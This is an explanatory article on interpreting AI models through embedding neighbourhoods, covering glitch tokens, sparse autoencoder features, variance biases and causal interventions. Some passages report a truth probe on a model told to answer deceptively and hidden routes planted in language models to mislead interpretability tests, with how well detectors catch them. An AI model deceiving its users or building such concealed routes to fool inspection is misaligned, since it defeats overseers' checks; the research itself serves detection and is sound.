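Such examples are hard to judge without knowing how often ordinary tokens fail, so Rumbelow and Watkins prompted GPT-3 to repeat all 50,257 tokens. It repeated all but a few thousand. They tested the rest on ChatGPT, which failed to repeat 374. They classed 241 of these as merely confused, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT completed to "physics", and the other 133 as truly weird. Later additions brought that last group to 141.

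Of the 50 tokens closest to the centre in GPT-J, 37 are among the 141 that Rumbelow and Watkins listed as weird, whereas 50 random tokens would include 0.14 of them on average. The other 13 are single bytes that don't display as readable characters. The list of central tokens and the list of weird ones come from different models, so the overlap probably reflects similar gaps in the models' training text. Rumbelow and Watkins knew about the central tokens before they sorted the failures by hand, which may have influenced the sorting.

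They explained that the vocabulary came from text that later training largely left out. Commenters traced several of the names to r/counting, a Reddit forum where people count upwards one comment at a time. Its most active members posted so often that their usernames became tokens, but comments containing only numbers are an obvious thing to filter out before training. ChatGPT repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182", which suggests that this token was rare in the training text rather than absent.

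In GPT2-xl, however, the odd tokens tended to be as far from the centre as possible, so being near the centre was not a general sign of an odd token.

### Why rarely trained tokens have similar vectors

Training raises the score of the token that really came next and lowers the scores of the others. In its simplest form, each prediction changes the output row of token i by

e_i ← e_i + η (y_i − p_i) h

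where η is the step size and y_i is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. An unused token always has y_i = 0, so each step moves its row slightly in the direction −h. All unused tokens receive nearly the same pushes, and their rows end up pointing in similar directions.

In a separate input table, prediction errors update a row only when its token appears in the text. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. If each step removes 0.001% of a row's length, a row that nothing else changes has less than 1% of its original length after 500,000 steps.

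These two effects probably explain the difference between GPT-J and GPT2-xl. GPT-J has a separate input table, in which unused rows would stay near their starting values or shrink. This fits the distances Rumbelow and Watkins listed, where 28 of the 50 most central tokens are between 0.0618 and 0.0642 from the centre. GPT2-xl has tied embeddings, so the output updates also move its input vectors and push unused tokens away from the rest.

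Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used this reasoning to search for under-trained tokens. For models with tied embeddings, they average the rows of tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders reserved for later. They then calculate each token's cosine distance from that average and flag tokens with a small distance as possibly under-trained. This is a neighbour check with the average as the query and the vocabulary as the candidate pool. For models with separate input and output tables, they rank tokens by the length of their input vectors, which cosine similarity ignores. Rumbelow and Watkins had rejected short vectors as an explanation, but they proved useful for these models.

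Land and Bartolo also repeated the cosine search in two ways, first subtracting the average output row and then removing only the leading principal direction. In Gemma 2B, the number of confirmed tokens rose from 3,161 to 3,310 with the first method and fell to 2,889 with the second. It changed by fewer than ten in the six other models they compared, so the arbitrary shift in the output table had little effect here.

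The shared direction of unused tokens may also explain some of the junk hubs that Nielsen and colleagues found, such as padding markers.

### Confirming the candidates by prompting

For each model, Land and Bartolo tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens, leaving out incomplete characters and tokens that ordinary text never produces. They used three prompts designed to make the token an almost certain continuation, for example by showing a device that had repeated its input in many trials. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% in all three.

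Land and Bartolo could check the method more fully on OLMo v1.7, whose training data is public. The indicators closely tracked how often each token occurred in training. When they ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens, 191 failed, and 175 of those were among the 993 most suspicious. The failure rate was 17.6% among the suspicious tokens and 0.03% among the rest. Checking the vectors therefore identified 92% of the failures, although OLMo could repeat most of the flagged tokens.

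The last column of this table divides the confirmed tokens by the size of the vocabulary:

| Model | Vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 | 0.02% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 | 0.06% |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 | 0.13% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 | 0.40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
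| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.62% |

Land and Bartolo give 0.1% to 1% as the typical range. In Qwen1.5, 83% of the tested tokens failed, so the 2% cutoff probably missed many more. GPT-NeoX had very few, probably in part because its developers built the vocabulary from its training data. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" failed in GPT-J but was not among the confirmed tokens in GPT-2, the model OpenAI created this vocabulary for.

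Failing the repetition test doesn't always mean that a token is under-trained. Jamba, a model from AI21, was clearly trained with its start-of-text marker, but it gave that marker a probability of only about one in 100 million. A model doesn't learn to predict a token that it only ever receives as input.

Outsiders can't read the embedding tables of closed models, so Land and Bartolo tested these models on suspicious strings they had picked using related open models or published vocabularies. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed on many of these strings. GPT-4o has a different vocabulary and failed on different tokens. Strings that confused Claude 2.1 had no apparent effect on the Claude 3 models. All these models date from 2024 or earlier. A new vocabulary can bring new under-trained tokens, so each one needs its own search.

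### Neighbourhoods of learned features

The vocabulary tables contain only tokens. To find broader concepts, researchers use sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released that March. An autoencoder approximates an internal vector x by

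x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, with fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is its activity, and training sets wᵢ, bᵢ and b. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The squared term measures the reconstruction error, while the other term penalises activity and so keeps most features at zero. The three sets of features, called dictionaries, held about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. An analyst should drop such features from the candidate pool, because no text shows what they represent.

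Templeton and colleagues measured closeness by the cosine similarity between feature directions. They found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, also in San Francisco, near the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite and Solano County were further away, and those for attractions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still. Around a feature for immunology, they found separate clusters for weakened immune systems, particular diseases and vaccines. Legal and social immunity formed another cluster, far from the medical ones. Around a feature for inner conflict, features for balancing trade-offs were close to those for opposing principles but relatively far from those for guilt and emotional struggle.

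The names of these features came mainly from the texts that activated them most strongly. To test some of the names, the researchers held a feature at a chosen level while the model wrote. These are some of the results in *Scaling Monosemanticity*:

| Feature | Level, relative to its observed maximum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 times | The model described itself as the bridge |
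| Errors in code | 3 times | It invented an error message for correct code |
| Errors in code | −5 times | It gave the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug |
| Addition | 5 times | It gave 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2 |

The evidence for the error feature is especially good because turning it up and down had opposite effects, both of which fit its name. The feature was inactive on a misspelling in an English sentence, so it isn't a general typo detector. In another experiment, Templeton and colleagues asked the model to forget a word, and it replied that it had. With the inner conflict feature set to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and wrote that it could not forget.

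These experiments test the names of individual features, but not whether features that point in similar directions have similar effects, as someone might infer from the neighbourhoods.

Feature names may also be too narrow. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the "Golden Gate Bridge feature" is usually active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had noted that its weaker activity extends to other San Francisco landmarks. Setting the feature to ten times its maximum had a dramatic effect, but that is far outside its normal range, so the result does not show what the feature does at ordinary levels. A neighbourhood may therefore look more neatly organised than it is if its features are all named from their strongest examples.

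### How much depends on the dictionary

The neighbours available to a feature depend on which other features the autoencoder happened to learn. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Each feature has two vectors, the w that detects it and the d that adds it back. They matched features one to one between the two autoencoders to maximise the average cosine similarity, once using w and once using d. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same match both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7.

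For Pythia 160M, a small language model, two dictionaries of 32,768 features shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, they shared 30%. Taking each feature's nearest neighbour in the other dictionary gave nearly the same results as the one-to-one matching. When nine autoencoders were trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the others.

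Some unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in another dictionary responded to short fragments inside longer words, and their similarity was only 0.10. A neighbour search in that dictionary could easily miss the legal feature, even though both autoencoders had learned from the same model.

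Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Autoencoders that penalise activity, as Anthropic's did, overlapped more than those that keep a fixed number of the most active features. Anthropic's dictionaries were also much larger than any that Paulo and Belrose tested, so we can't apply the 30% figure directly to Claude 3 Sonnet.

An autoencoder's size also changes how finely it divides a concept. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. A list of ten neighbours could therefore include other Californian places in the smallest dictionary but only aspects of San Francisco in the largest. The largest dictionary had about 11 times as many active features as the smallest, so San Francisco features made up roughly the same share of both. Increasing k with the number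 of active features would make the lists easier to compare. It wouldn't help with features missing from a dictionary, such as the earthquake features that appeared only in the two larger ones.

An analyst can compare feature directions from different autoencoders if they come from the same layer of the same model. For example, the analyst can take the Golden Gate direction from one autoencoder and list its nearest neighbours in that autoencoder and in another. If both lists are about San Francisco, the general theme doesn't depend on one training run, even if few individual features match.

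### Where feature neighbourhoods stand in late 2026

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team no longer treats fully decomposing a model as its main goal and has moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text may reveal less. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has also proven difficult, while translating its internal activity into text has been easier. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

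Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a newer tool, the J++ lens, for reading out concepts from a model's intermediate layers. It uses Jacobians, tables of derivatives that show how small changes in one vector affect another. The lens fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster of internal vectors, combines them into one linear map per layer, and filters out spurious tokens. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did.

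This change in priorities, together with the dependence on seed and size, makes feature neighbourhoods more useful for finding candidates to test than for listing everything a model represents, though the change doesn't show that the neighbourhoods are wrong. Templeton and colleagues already used them to find candidates, looking through the neighbours of interesting features for others.

### Stating the prediction before the test

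The two studies of odd tokens show why it helps to state a prediction first. Rumbelow and Watkins were exploring, so an insult, an evasion or a misspelling could count as strange behaviour. Land and Bartolo applied a numerical threshold to every candidate, which let them count failures and compare models.

Feature neighbourhoods need the same discipline, because someone who reads a model's output after turning up a feature can usually find something that fits. Suppose that the claim is that the Alcatraz and Golden Gate features are neighbours because both relate to San Francisco. A test could go as follows:

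1. Write down the predicted behaviour. Turning up the Alcatraz feature should make the model mention San Francisco more often when someone asks it to suggest a weekend trip.
2. Fix the measure and the threshold, for instance a rise of at least 20 percentage points in the share of 200 answers that name the city.
3. Include a feature that separates the rival explanations. If the Isle of Skye feature raises mentions of San Francisco just as much, a general link to tourism is the better explanation.
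4. Turn up some randomly chosen features by the same multiple of their maximum, to see how often any strong disturbance produces the result.
5. Repeat the test with the closest match to the Alcatraz feature in a second dictionary, and report every feature tested, including those that had no effect.

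## Testing whether the model uses what the neighbours share

A property that the neighbours share may not affect the model's output, because later layers may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, gives the same warning about trained probes.

A property that barely affects the neighbours can also determine much of the output, because cosine similarity and the network's next layer give different weights to the same direction. Suppose a property moves a vector a distance a along some direction, and the next layer multiplies this direction by b. The output then moves by ab, while the property contributes about a² to the dot product of two items. Training can make up for a small a with a large b, but b doesn't affect the cosine. A property with a tenth of another's variance needs a weight only about 3.2 (√10) times as large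 to influence the output equally.

### Two features that matter equally

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, measured this gap in small networks that had to compute two known functions. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones, and the network gave two yes-or-no answers:

- easy = A
- hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

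The easy feature is the value of a single input. The hard feature is the parity of four other inputs, which is 1 when an odd number of them are on. Parity is hard to learn because even three of the four inputs give no clue to the answer. The remaining inputs were random, and the network had to learn to ignore them. (The paper's appendix describes a slightly different set-up, with 64 inputs and four copies of the easy one. The results were similar with a single copy.)

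The network had four hidden layers, and the last one held 64 numbers. After training, it answered both questions perfectly on inputs it had not seen. Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained. They fitted a linear regression that predicts the hidden vector h from the feature's value f, and calculated

R² = 1 − (average of ‖Wf − h‖²) / (average of ‖h‖²)

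with the mean vector subtracted first. W holds the regression's coefficients. As Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in a follow-up, *Representation biases*, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%.

A plot of the two leading principal directions showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, with no visible sign of parity. When the researchers kept only those two directions, the network still got the easy feature right every time, but its accuracy on parity fell to chance. It recovered only when they kept at least four directions.

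### What the imbalance does to a neighbour list

These percentages allow a rough calculation of what a neighbour check would find, though it is an illustration and not one of the paper's results. The calculation assumes that both features are balanced and lie in perpendicular directions, that they explain exactly 50% and 5% of the variance, and that the remaining 45% is noise unrelated to either. It also treats every vector as having length one. If two items agree on a feature, their cosine rises by that feature's share of the variance, and if they disagree, it falls by the same amount.

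| Features that two items share | Expected cosine |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.55 |
| Easy only | 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45 |
| Hard only | −0.50 + 0.05 = −0.45 |
| Neither | −0.50 − 0.05 = −0.55 |

An item that shares only the hard feature, parity, with the query is almost as far away as one that shares neither feature. Nearly every neighbour will therefore share the easy feature, and parity can affect only their order.

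Parity creates a gap of 0.10 in cosine, but how much this affects the order of the neighbours depends on the noise. If the noise is spread evenly over d dimensions, its variance in each is 0.45/d, so its contribution to the cosine of two items has a standard deviation of √(d × (0.45/d)²) = 0.45/√d.

| | Noise in 10 dimensions | Noise in 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the cosine | 0.14 | 0.045 |
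| Chance that an item sharing both features outranks one sharing only the easy feature | 69% | 94% |
| Share of the top ten with the query's parity, from 40 candidates (ten of each kind) | 64% | 87% |

With 10 noisy dimensions, the listed items match the query's parity only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance. With 100, the random contributions largely cancel and the match in parity becomes clear. A larger pool also helps, because the ten best matches out of 1,000 come from the extreme end of the similarity distribution, where items that share both features are over-represented. Such items would then make up more than 80% of the list even with 10 noisy dimensions.

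The hard feature can therefore show up in a scored check, provided that someone has labelled the items by parity. Without that label, an analyst would see that all the neighbours share the easy feature and probably stop there. Similarly, in Lampinen and colleagues' t-SNE plots, parity was fairly easy to see when the network had learned one easy feature, but with four it was hard to tell that anything else separated the clusters.

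### Why one feature takes up more room

Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, and that feature's variance kept growing while the network learned parity. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on parity first and then added the easy feature, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated.

Another part of the gap comes from the many ways to compute parity. A network can combine the four inputs in different orders, and the intermediate results account for variance that a regression on parity alone misses. The researchers therefore also measured the variance explained by all 16 combinations of the four inputs. With this measure, the gap disappeared in networks that had learned parity first but remained large in networks that had learned both features together.

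In another experiment, the networks learned two easy and two hard features. At each difficulty, one feature was present in 50% of the examples and the other in 10%. The rare features explained less variance than common ones of the same difficulty, although the networks computed all four perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that common features get more training updates and so develop earlier. Some of the difference may also follow directly from the frequencies. If a feature is present in a share p of the items and always shifts the vector by the same distance, its variance is proportional to p(1 − p). That is 0.25 for the common feature and 0.09 for the rare one, so the rare feature would explain 36% as much variance even if the network shifted the vector equally far for both.

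The bias towards easy features has exceptions. Fully trained networks slightly favoured the hard feature when training used the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off neurons. ResNets, a common type of image network, favoured shape over colour in pictures of single objects, although they had learned colour first. An analyst therefore can't assume that the neighbours under-represent complex properties and correct for the bias by a fixed amount.

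### Flipping each answer separately

Lampinen and colleagues used a causal intervention to test whether the network uses either direction, which the variance figures don't show. For each feature, they took the hidden vector that the regression predicted when the feature was present, and subtracted the one it predicted when the feature was absent. They then added or subtracted multiples of this difference in the last hidden layer and recorded the network's answers.

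Moving along the easy direction flipped the easy answer for every test item and left every parity answer unchanged. Moving along the hard direction flipped every parity answer and affected the easy answers only when the shift was very large. The network therefore uses both directions, each for its own output. Flipping parity took a smaller shift, as expected from its lower variance. In the illustration above, switching the feature's value takes a step of 2√0.05, or 0.45, for the hard feature and 2√0.5, or 1.41, for the easy one.

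This case is unusually favourable for an intervention because only one linear step separates the last hidden layer from the answers, and the researchers knew both features in advance.

### Models that look alike but compute different things

Variance also distorts comparisons between whole models. In the 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues compared networks trained on the easy task, the hard task or both, with five networks for each combination. They used representational similarity analysis, which calculates the distances between all pairs of items in each of two networks and correlates the two sets.

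The networks that had learned both tasks looked very similar to those that had learned only the easy one, and very different from those that had learned only the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard task did not look particularly similar even to each other. In a related comparison, networks trained on several hard tasks resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs. The original experiments used Euclidean distance, which depends on variance, but cosine distance gave similar results.

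The follow-up gives homomorphic encryption, a method of calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it, as an extreme case. Each step turns encrypted numbers into new encrypted numbers, and decrypting the last ones gives the correct answer. The encryption hides what the numbers represent, so comparing them by cosine would reveal nothing useful about the calculation. Such calculations are too slow for most practical purposes, and there is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce them. But they show that a system can use a property without representing it in an easily readable form.

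### Same function, different geometry, and the reverse

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied a two-layer linear network, which turns an input x into a hidden vector h = W₁x and an output y = W₂h. As in the recommender systems discussed earlier, an invertible change to W₁ can be undone in W₂, so the hidden vectors can change while the outputs stay the same. Braun and colleagues derived all the pairs of weight matrices that solve a given task equally well, and found that the hidden vectors could take almost any arrangement. For a task about items in a hierarchy, they chose weights that placed the items' hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant, and the outputs stayed correct.

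They also did this with a nonlinear network trained to recognise handwritten digits. They reshaped its hidden activity for 1,024 images to look like a picture of two elephants, while requiring the predicted digit to stay the same for every training image. The nearest neighbours in such a layer would reflect the elephant picture as well as the digits.

Conversely, two networks can have identical neighbour lists and give different answers, because changing W₂ alone changes the output but leaves every hidden vector unchanged. Braun and colleagues also tested how well a linear regression could predict one network's hidden vectors from another's. The result depended mainly on which family of solutions the networks belonged to, and only slightly on whether they computed the same function.

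Their own analysis also contains the best reply to this pessimism, because real networks don't pick their weights at random from all the possible solutions. Suppose that the weights themselves are noisy. An error in W₂ does more damage when the hidden vectors are long, and an error in W₁ does more damage when W₂ is large. For suitably scaled noise and P training examples, the expected error is

(1/2P) (‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + c)

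where X holds the inputs and c depends only on the data. These are the same two quantities that the separate penalties in the recommender example keep small, and they have the same effect here. The solutions that minimise them can differ only by a rotation or reflection, so the training data fully determine the similarities between the hidden vectors. Braun and colleagues call such representations task-specific. Robustness to noise in the inputs doesn't force a network to have them, and neither does good performance on new data.

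In the experiments with digits, adding redundant or rescaled neurons left the network's function unchanged but made its accuracy fall faster when its weights were noisy. Training methods that keep weights small may therefore push networks towards task-specific representations, which would help explain why neighbour lists so often make sense.

Whether a representation is task-specific is a separate question from the 50-to-5 split that Lampinen and colleagues measured. The linear theory predicts that two balanced, independent outputs of equal size would get equal shares of the variance, but it doesn't cover that experiment because a linear network cannot compute parity. Robustness to noisy weights gives some reason to trust that neighbours relate to the task, but it doesn't guarantee that they reflect each part of the task in proportion to its importance.

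### Reading human values from the neighbours of words

*Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, the study of value words mentioned at the start, distinguishes weak alignment from strong alignment. A weakly aligned system usually gives acceptable answers, while strong alignment requires a system to understand values, reason about people's intentions and represent the effects of actions.

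The study looked up the neighbours of *dignity*, *fairness* and *well-being* in three sets of vectors. Two came from Latent Semantic Analysis and word2vec. The third came from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, with an English dictionary as the candidate pool. These are some of its results for the OpenAI model:

| Query | Selected neighbours, with cosine |
|---|---|
| dignity | decency (0.82), honor (0.73), esteem (0.68), arrogance (0.58) |
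| fairness | fair (0.77), unfair (0.70), justice (0.69), farness (0.67) |
| well-being | wellfare (0.58), thrivingness (0.57), happiness (0.55), fellness (0.55) |

The study treats odd neighbours such as *farness* as signs of semantic limitations in how language models may understand values, and as another reason the models fail to achieve strong alignment. The lists do support the narrower claim that spelling influences these vectors. *Unfair* is a less informative neighbour because embeddings often place opposites close together.

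The lists alone do not establish the conclusion about alignment. The study tested the behaviour of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, but its vectors came from text-embedding-3-large, a separate model for comparing texts. The study also didn't ask people to judge the same word pairs, so it didn't measure how far the lists differ from human associations. Most importantly, the vector for *dignity* is the same in every situation, so it cannot explain why a chatbot identifies a threat to dignity in one conversation and misses it in another.

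The study's prompts are much better evidence, because they tested what the chatbots did. All three correctly discussed dignity when a question mentioned it. In another prompt, a wealthy family on a picnic asks two servants to take turns holding up a corner of a canopy in place of a missing pole. ChatGPT and Copilot proposed a rota without questioning the request, while Gemini objected in some attempts and complied in another. The tests date from 2023 and early 2024 and used only a handful of scenarios, so they don't describe current models, but they show failures that no one could have predicted from the neighbours of *dignity*.

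To show that a model's representation of dignity affects its advice, a researcher would need vectors from the model that gives the advice, taken while it processes a scenario. The researcher could write many pairs of scenarios that differ only in whether someone's dignity is at stake, and find a direction that separates the vectors for the two kinds. The decisive test would be to remove that direction from the model's vectors on new scenarios and see whether objections to indignity disappear from its advice while its advice on unrelated matters stays the same. Even a clear result would show only that the model uses the direction in these situations, not how well it aligns with human values in general.

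### How to run a causal intervention

The basic method works on any model whose internal vectors we can change. Let h be a vector at a chosen layer and token, μ the average vector there, and u a unit vector that represents the property. A simple way to find u is to average the vectors of items with the property, subtract the average for items without it, and divide the result by its length.

1. Write down what should change and what should stay the same. If a football model uses the position encoded in a left back's vector, giving him a striker's position should move his predicted next action up the pitch, but should not change the predicted score of a match he isn't playing in.
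2. Change the vector in one of three ways:
   - Erase the property: h′ = h − (u · (h − μ)) u
   - Swap it with the value from another item s: h′ = h + (u · s − u · h) u
   - Add it with strength λ: h′ = h + λu
3. Let the model continue from h′, and measure the average change e in the output.
4. Repeat the measurement with many random directions in place of u, at the same layer and token. Scale each change to the same length as the real one.
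5. Compare the effect with the random ones: z = (e − mean of random effects) / (standard deviation of random effects).
6. Check the outputs that should have stayed the same, and check that the model still gives sensible answers.

Suppose swapping in the striker's position moves the predicted action 8 metres up the pitch, while random changes of the same size move it 1 metre on average, with a standard deviation of 2 metres. Then z is 3.5. An effect of 2 metres would give a z of only 0.5, making it indistinguishable from the effect of a random change.

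Matching the length in step 4 is especially important for erasure. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, a random direction typically accounts for about 0.1% of the variance. Erasing it barely changes the vector, so almost any real direction would look important by comparison.

Erasure is the most direct test of whether a model needs a property. Elazar and colleagues introduced this test in 2021 as amnesic probing. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes it as removing information about a property and checking whether the predictions change. If they don't change, the analyst should train a new probe on the edited vectors before interpreting the result. If the new probe can still recover the property, the erasure was incomplete and the model may be using what remains.

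Swapping tests whether the model uses the property's value and not just the presence of some signal. It also keeps the component along u at a value that occurs naturally. Adding is the easiest method to apply and to overdo, as when researchers set steered features to ten times their maximum.

### Closeness to a direction is not the same as use

A recent experiment shows why testing whether a model uses information requires measuring its output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model that they had told to answer factual questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's vectors at layer 20 into features. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly small changes in them affected the model's choice between "True"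 and "False". Only 22 features appeared in the top 200 of both rankings. That is well above the 2.4 expected by chance, but most of the features best aligned with the probe were not among those that affected the answer most.

The researchers removed different sets of features and counted how many answers flipped. Removing 16 features that were high in both rankings flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that were high only in the probe's ranking flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Every answer was still a valid "True" or "False", so the model had not simply broken down.

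The random set is a weak control, because most autoencoder features are inactive on any given statement and removing them changes little. The features that only the probe favours are a fairer comparison. The gap between these and the shared features shrank when the researchers ranked the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. Removing the shared features then flipped 12% of answers, compared with 8.5% for the probe-only features and still 1% for random features.

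The flips are also limited as evidence because most went in one direction. On 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and the model did not become more accurate. Tiwari and colleagues interpret this as removing part of the evidence for truth, but the features could instead have favoured the word "True". Asking the same questions with the answers "Yes" and "No" would help distinguish the two explanations.

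### What a failed intervention means

An intervention with no effect is weaker evidence than it may seem. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) reports results from probes trained on six Pythia language models at eight stages of training. The probes could read the target property almost perfectly (AUC of at least 0.99) from the earliest stage tested, after 1,000 steps. Xun then added the probes' direction to the models' vectors. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage, this affected the correct answer no more than adding random directions of the same length did. It made the answer worse in four of the others and helped in one (z = 2.5). Chance alone would produce about two z-scores beyond ±2 in 48 tests, so the single success is not convincing.

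These results are good evidence that editing a direction from which a property can be read often fails to change behaviour as intended, but they don't prove that the models ignored the property. A probe's direction is the one that best predicts a label, and later layers may use a different one. The model may also hold copies of the property at other tokens or layers, which an edit in one place wouldn't change. Xun chose the simplest possible edit so that it would be comparable across models, and notes that steering may still be possible where this edit fails.

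*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) recommends testing several directions together, with controls, when changing one direction has no reliable effect. It compared two models that handle both images and text. In Chameleon-7B, changing a single direction had a clear effect. In the part of BAGEL that interprets images, a probe could read the property, but changing one direction had no reliable effect. Removing 16 directions together had an effect, but it was not specific to the property. The paper's explanation is that the information is entangled with the model's general abilities. With such a result, an analyst can report that the property is readable, but not whether the model uses it.

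### Right answers by the wrong route

A successful intervention can also mislead, because the changed vector may be one that the model would never produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If all natural vectors lie on or inside a circle of radius r centred on the origin, combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the circle. They also tested three common intervention methods on real models and found that all three produced vectors outside the natural distribution.

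Such a vector is harmless if its unnatural part doesn't affect the later layers. But it can activate neurons that are inactive on ordinary inputs. If those neurons happen to shift the output in the predicted direction, the analyst will conclude that the model normally uses the property, when the intervention produced the shift through a mechanism that ordinary inputs don't trigger.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how well analysts can detect this by planting hidden routes in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The routes were inactive on every ordinary test prompt and switched on only when an intervention pushed the later layers outside their normal range. Turning the routes off showed exactly which successful interventions had depended on them.

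The distance from an edited vector to its nearest natural neighbour is a poor safeguard against misleading successes. Its AUC for identifying them never exceeded 0.62 on any task, and in a task with the pronouns *he* and *she* it was between 0.21 and 0.46, which is worse than guessing. The misleading interventions often stayed closer to natural vectors than the genuine ones did.

Liu and Chen had more success with a test of the later layers. They limited each neuron in those layers to its normal range when the model gives the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test detected the misleading successes with an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden route pushed individual neurons outside their range. It was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, with an AUC of 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. More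 elaborate versions helped in some of these cases but not all.

Methods that search for an effective direction need particular caution. Distributed alignment search, for example, trains a direction so that swapping along it produces the expected answers, regardless of how the swap produces them. When Liu and Chen ran it in models with the more detectable kinds of planted route, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those routes.

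The problem seems uncommon in unmodified models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range, but in Qwen2.5-7B the figure was about 30% for one restricted search on subject–verb agreement. The true figures could be higher, because the test does not detect unnatural combinations of neurons that are each within their normal range.

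### Properties that nobody thought to test

Causal interventions can miss the same properties as the method used to choose what to test. An analyst who reads a neighbour list will tend to notice a property with high variance, test it, and confirm that the model uses it. Lampinen and colleagues point out that this leaves other properties untested. A large change along one direction can also overwhelm a second mechanism that normally contributes to the same output, so the tested property appears to be the only cause.

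It helps to start with the model's outputs and look for ones that the tested property does not explain. In the network with two features, erasing the easy direction would reduce accuracy on the easy feature to chance but leave every answer about parity correct. Those answers must depend on something else in the vector, even if no neighbour list has suggested what it is. The analyst could then group the items by their answers about parity, compare the average vectors of the two groups, and find the direction that cosine similarity barely reflected.

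## Testing whether the finding holds for new items and settings

A neighbour check can succeed on one set of players and fail on next season's. A club that uses player embeddings for recruitment needs to know whether the neighbours make sense for a player who wasn't in the training data, and whether they still do after a player changes clubs. It also needs to know whether a model with good neighbours makes good predictions in those cases. Each question needs its own evidence, because a model can do well on one and badly on another.

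### Lookup tables and encoders

A lookup table has one trained row for each item in the training data, so a new item has none. Even if the developer reserved a spare row, it still contains its starting values, so its nearest neighbours are meaningless. ScoutGPT stores its player vectors in a table, so a player who first appears after its training seasons has no trained row. Hong and colleagues give such a player a default location on the pitch based on his role, but that doesn't replace a trained vector.

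An encoder computes a vector from data about an item, such as a photograph or a record of someone's actions, so it can produce a vector for any item with data in the right format. But the vector may be poor, because the encoder may have learned only the differences that separate its training items.

### Fitting a vector for a new chess player

New items can be added to an embedding table by fitting rows for them afterwards. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) does this for chess players in a system that predicts their moves. Maia-3, an existing network that predicts human moves from the position and the players' ratings, proposes 16 moves. A small transformer then adjusts their probabilities, using chess engine evaluations where available and a vector of 32 numbers for the player. Since Maia-3 already takes the ratings into account, the vector should mostly record how a player differs from others of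 similar strength.

During training, the program replaces the player's ID with a generic one 10% of the time, which gives the table a usable row for unknown players. To add a new player, Carlson freezes the rest of the system and looks for the vector e that makes the player's past moves most probable:

e* = the e that minimises L(e) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(aₜ | sₜ, e)

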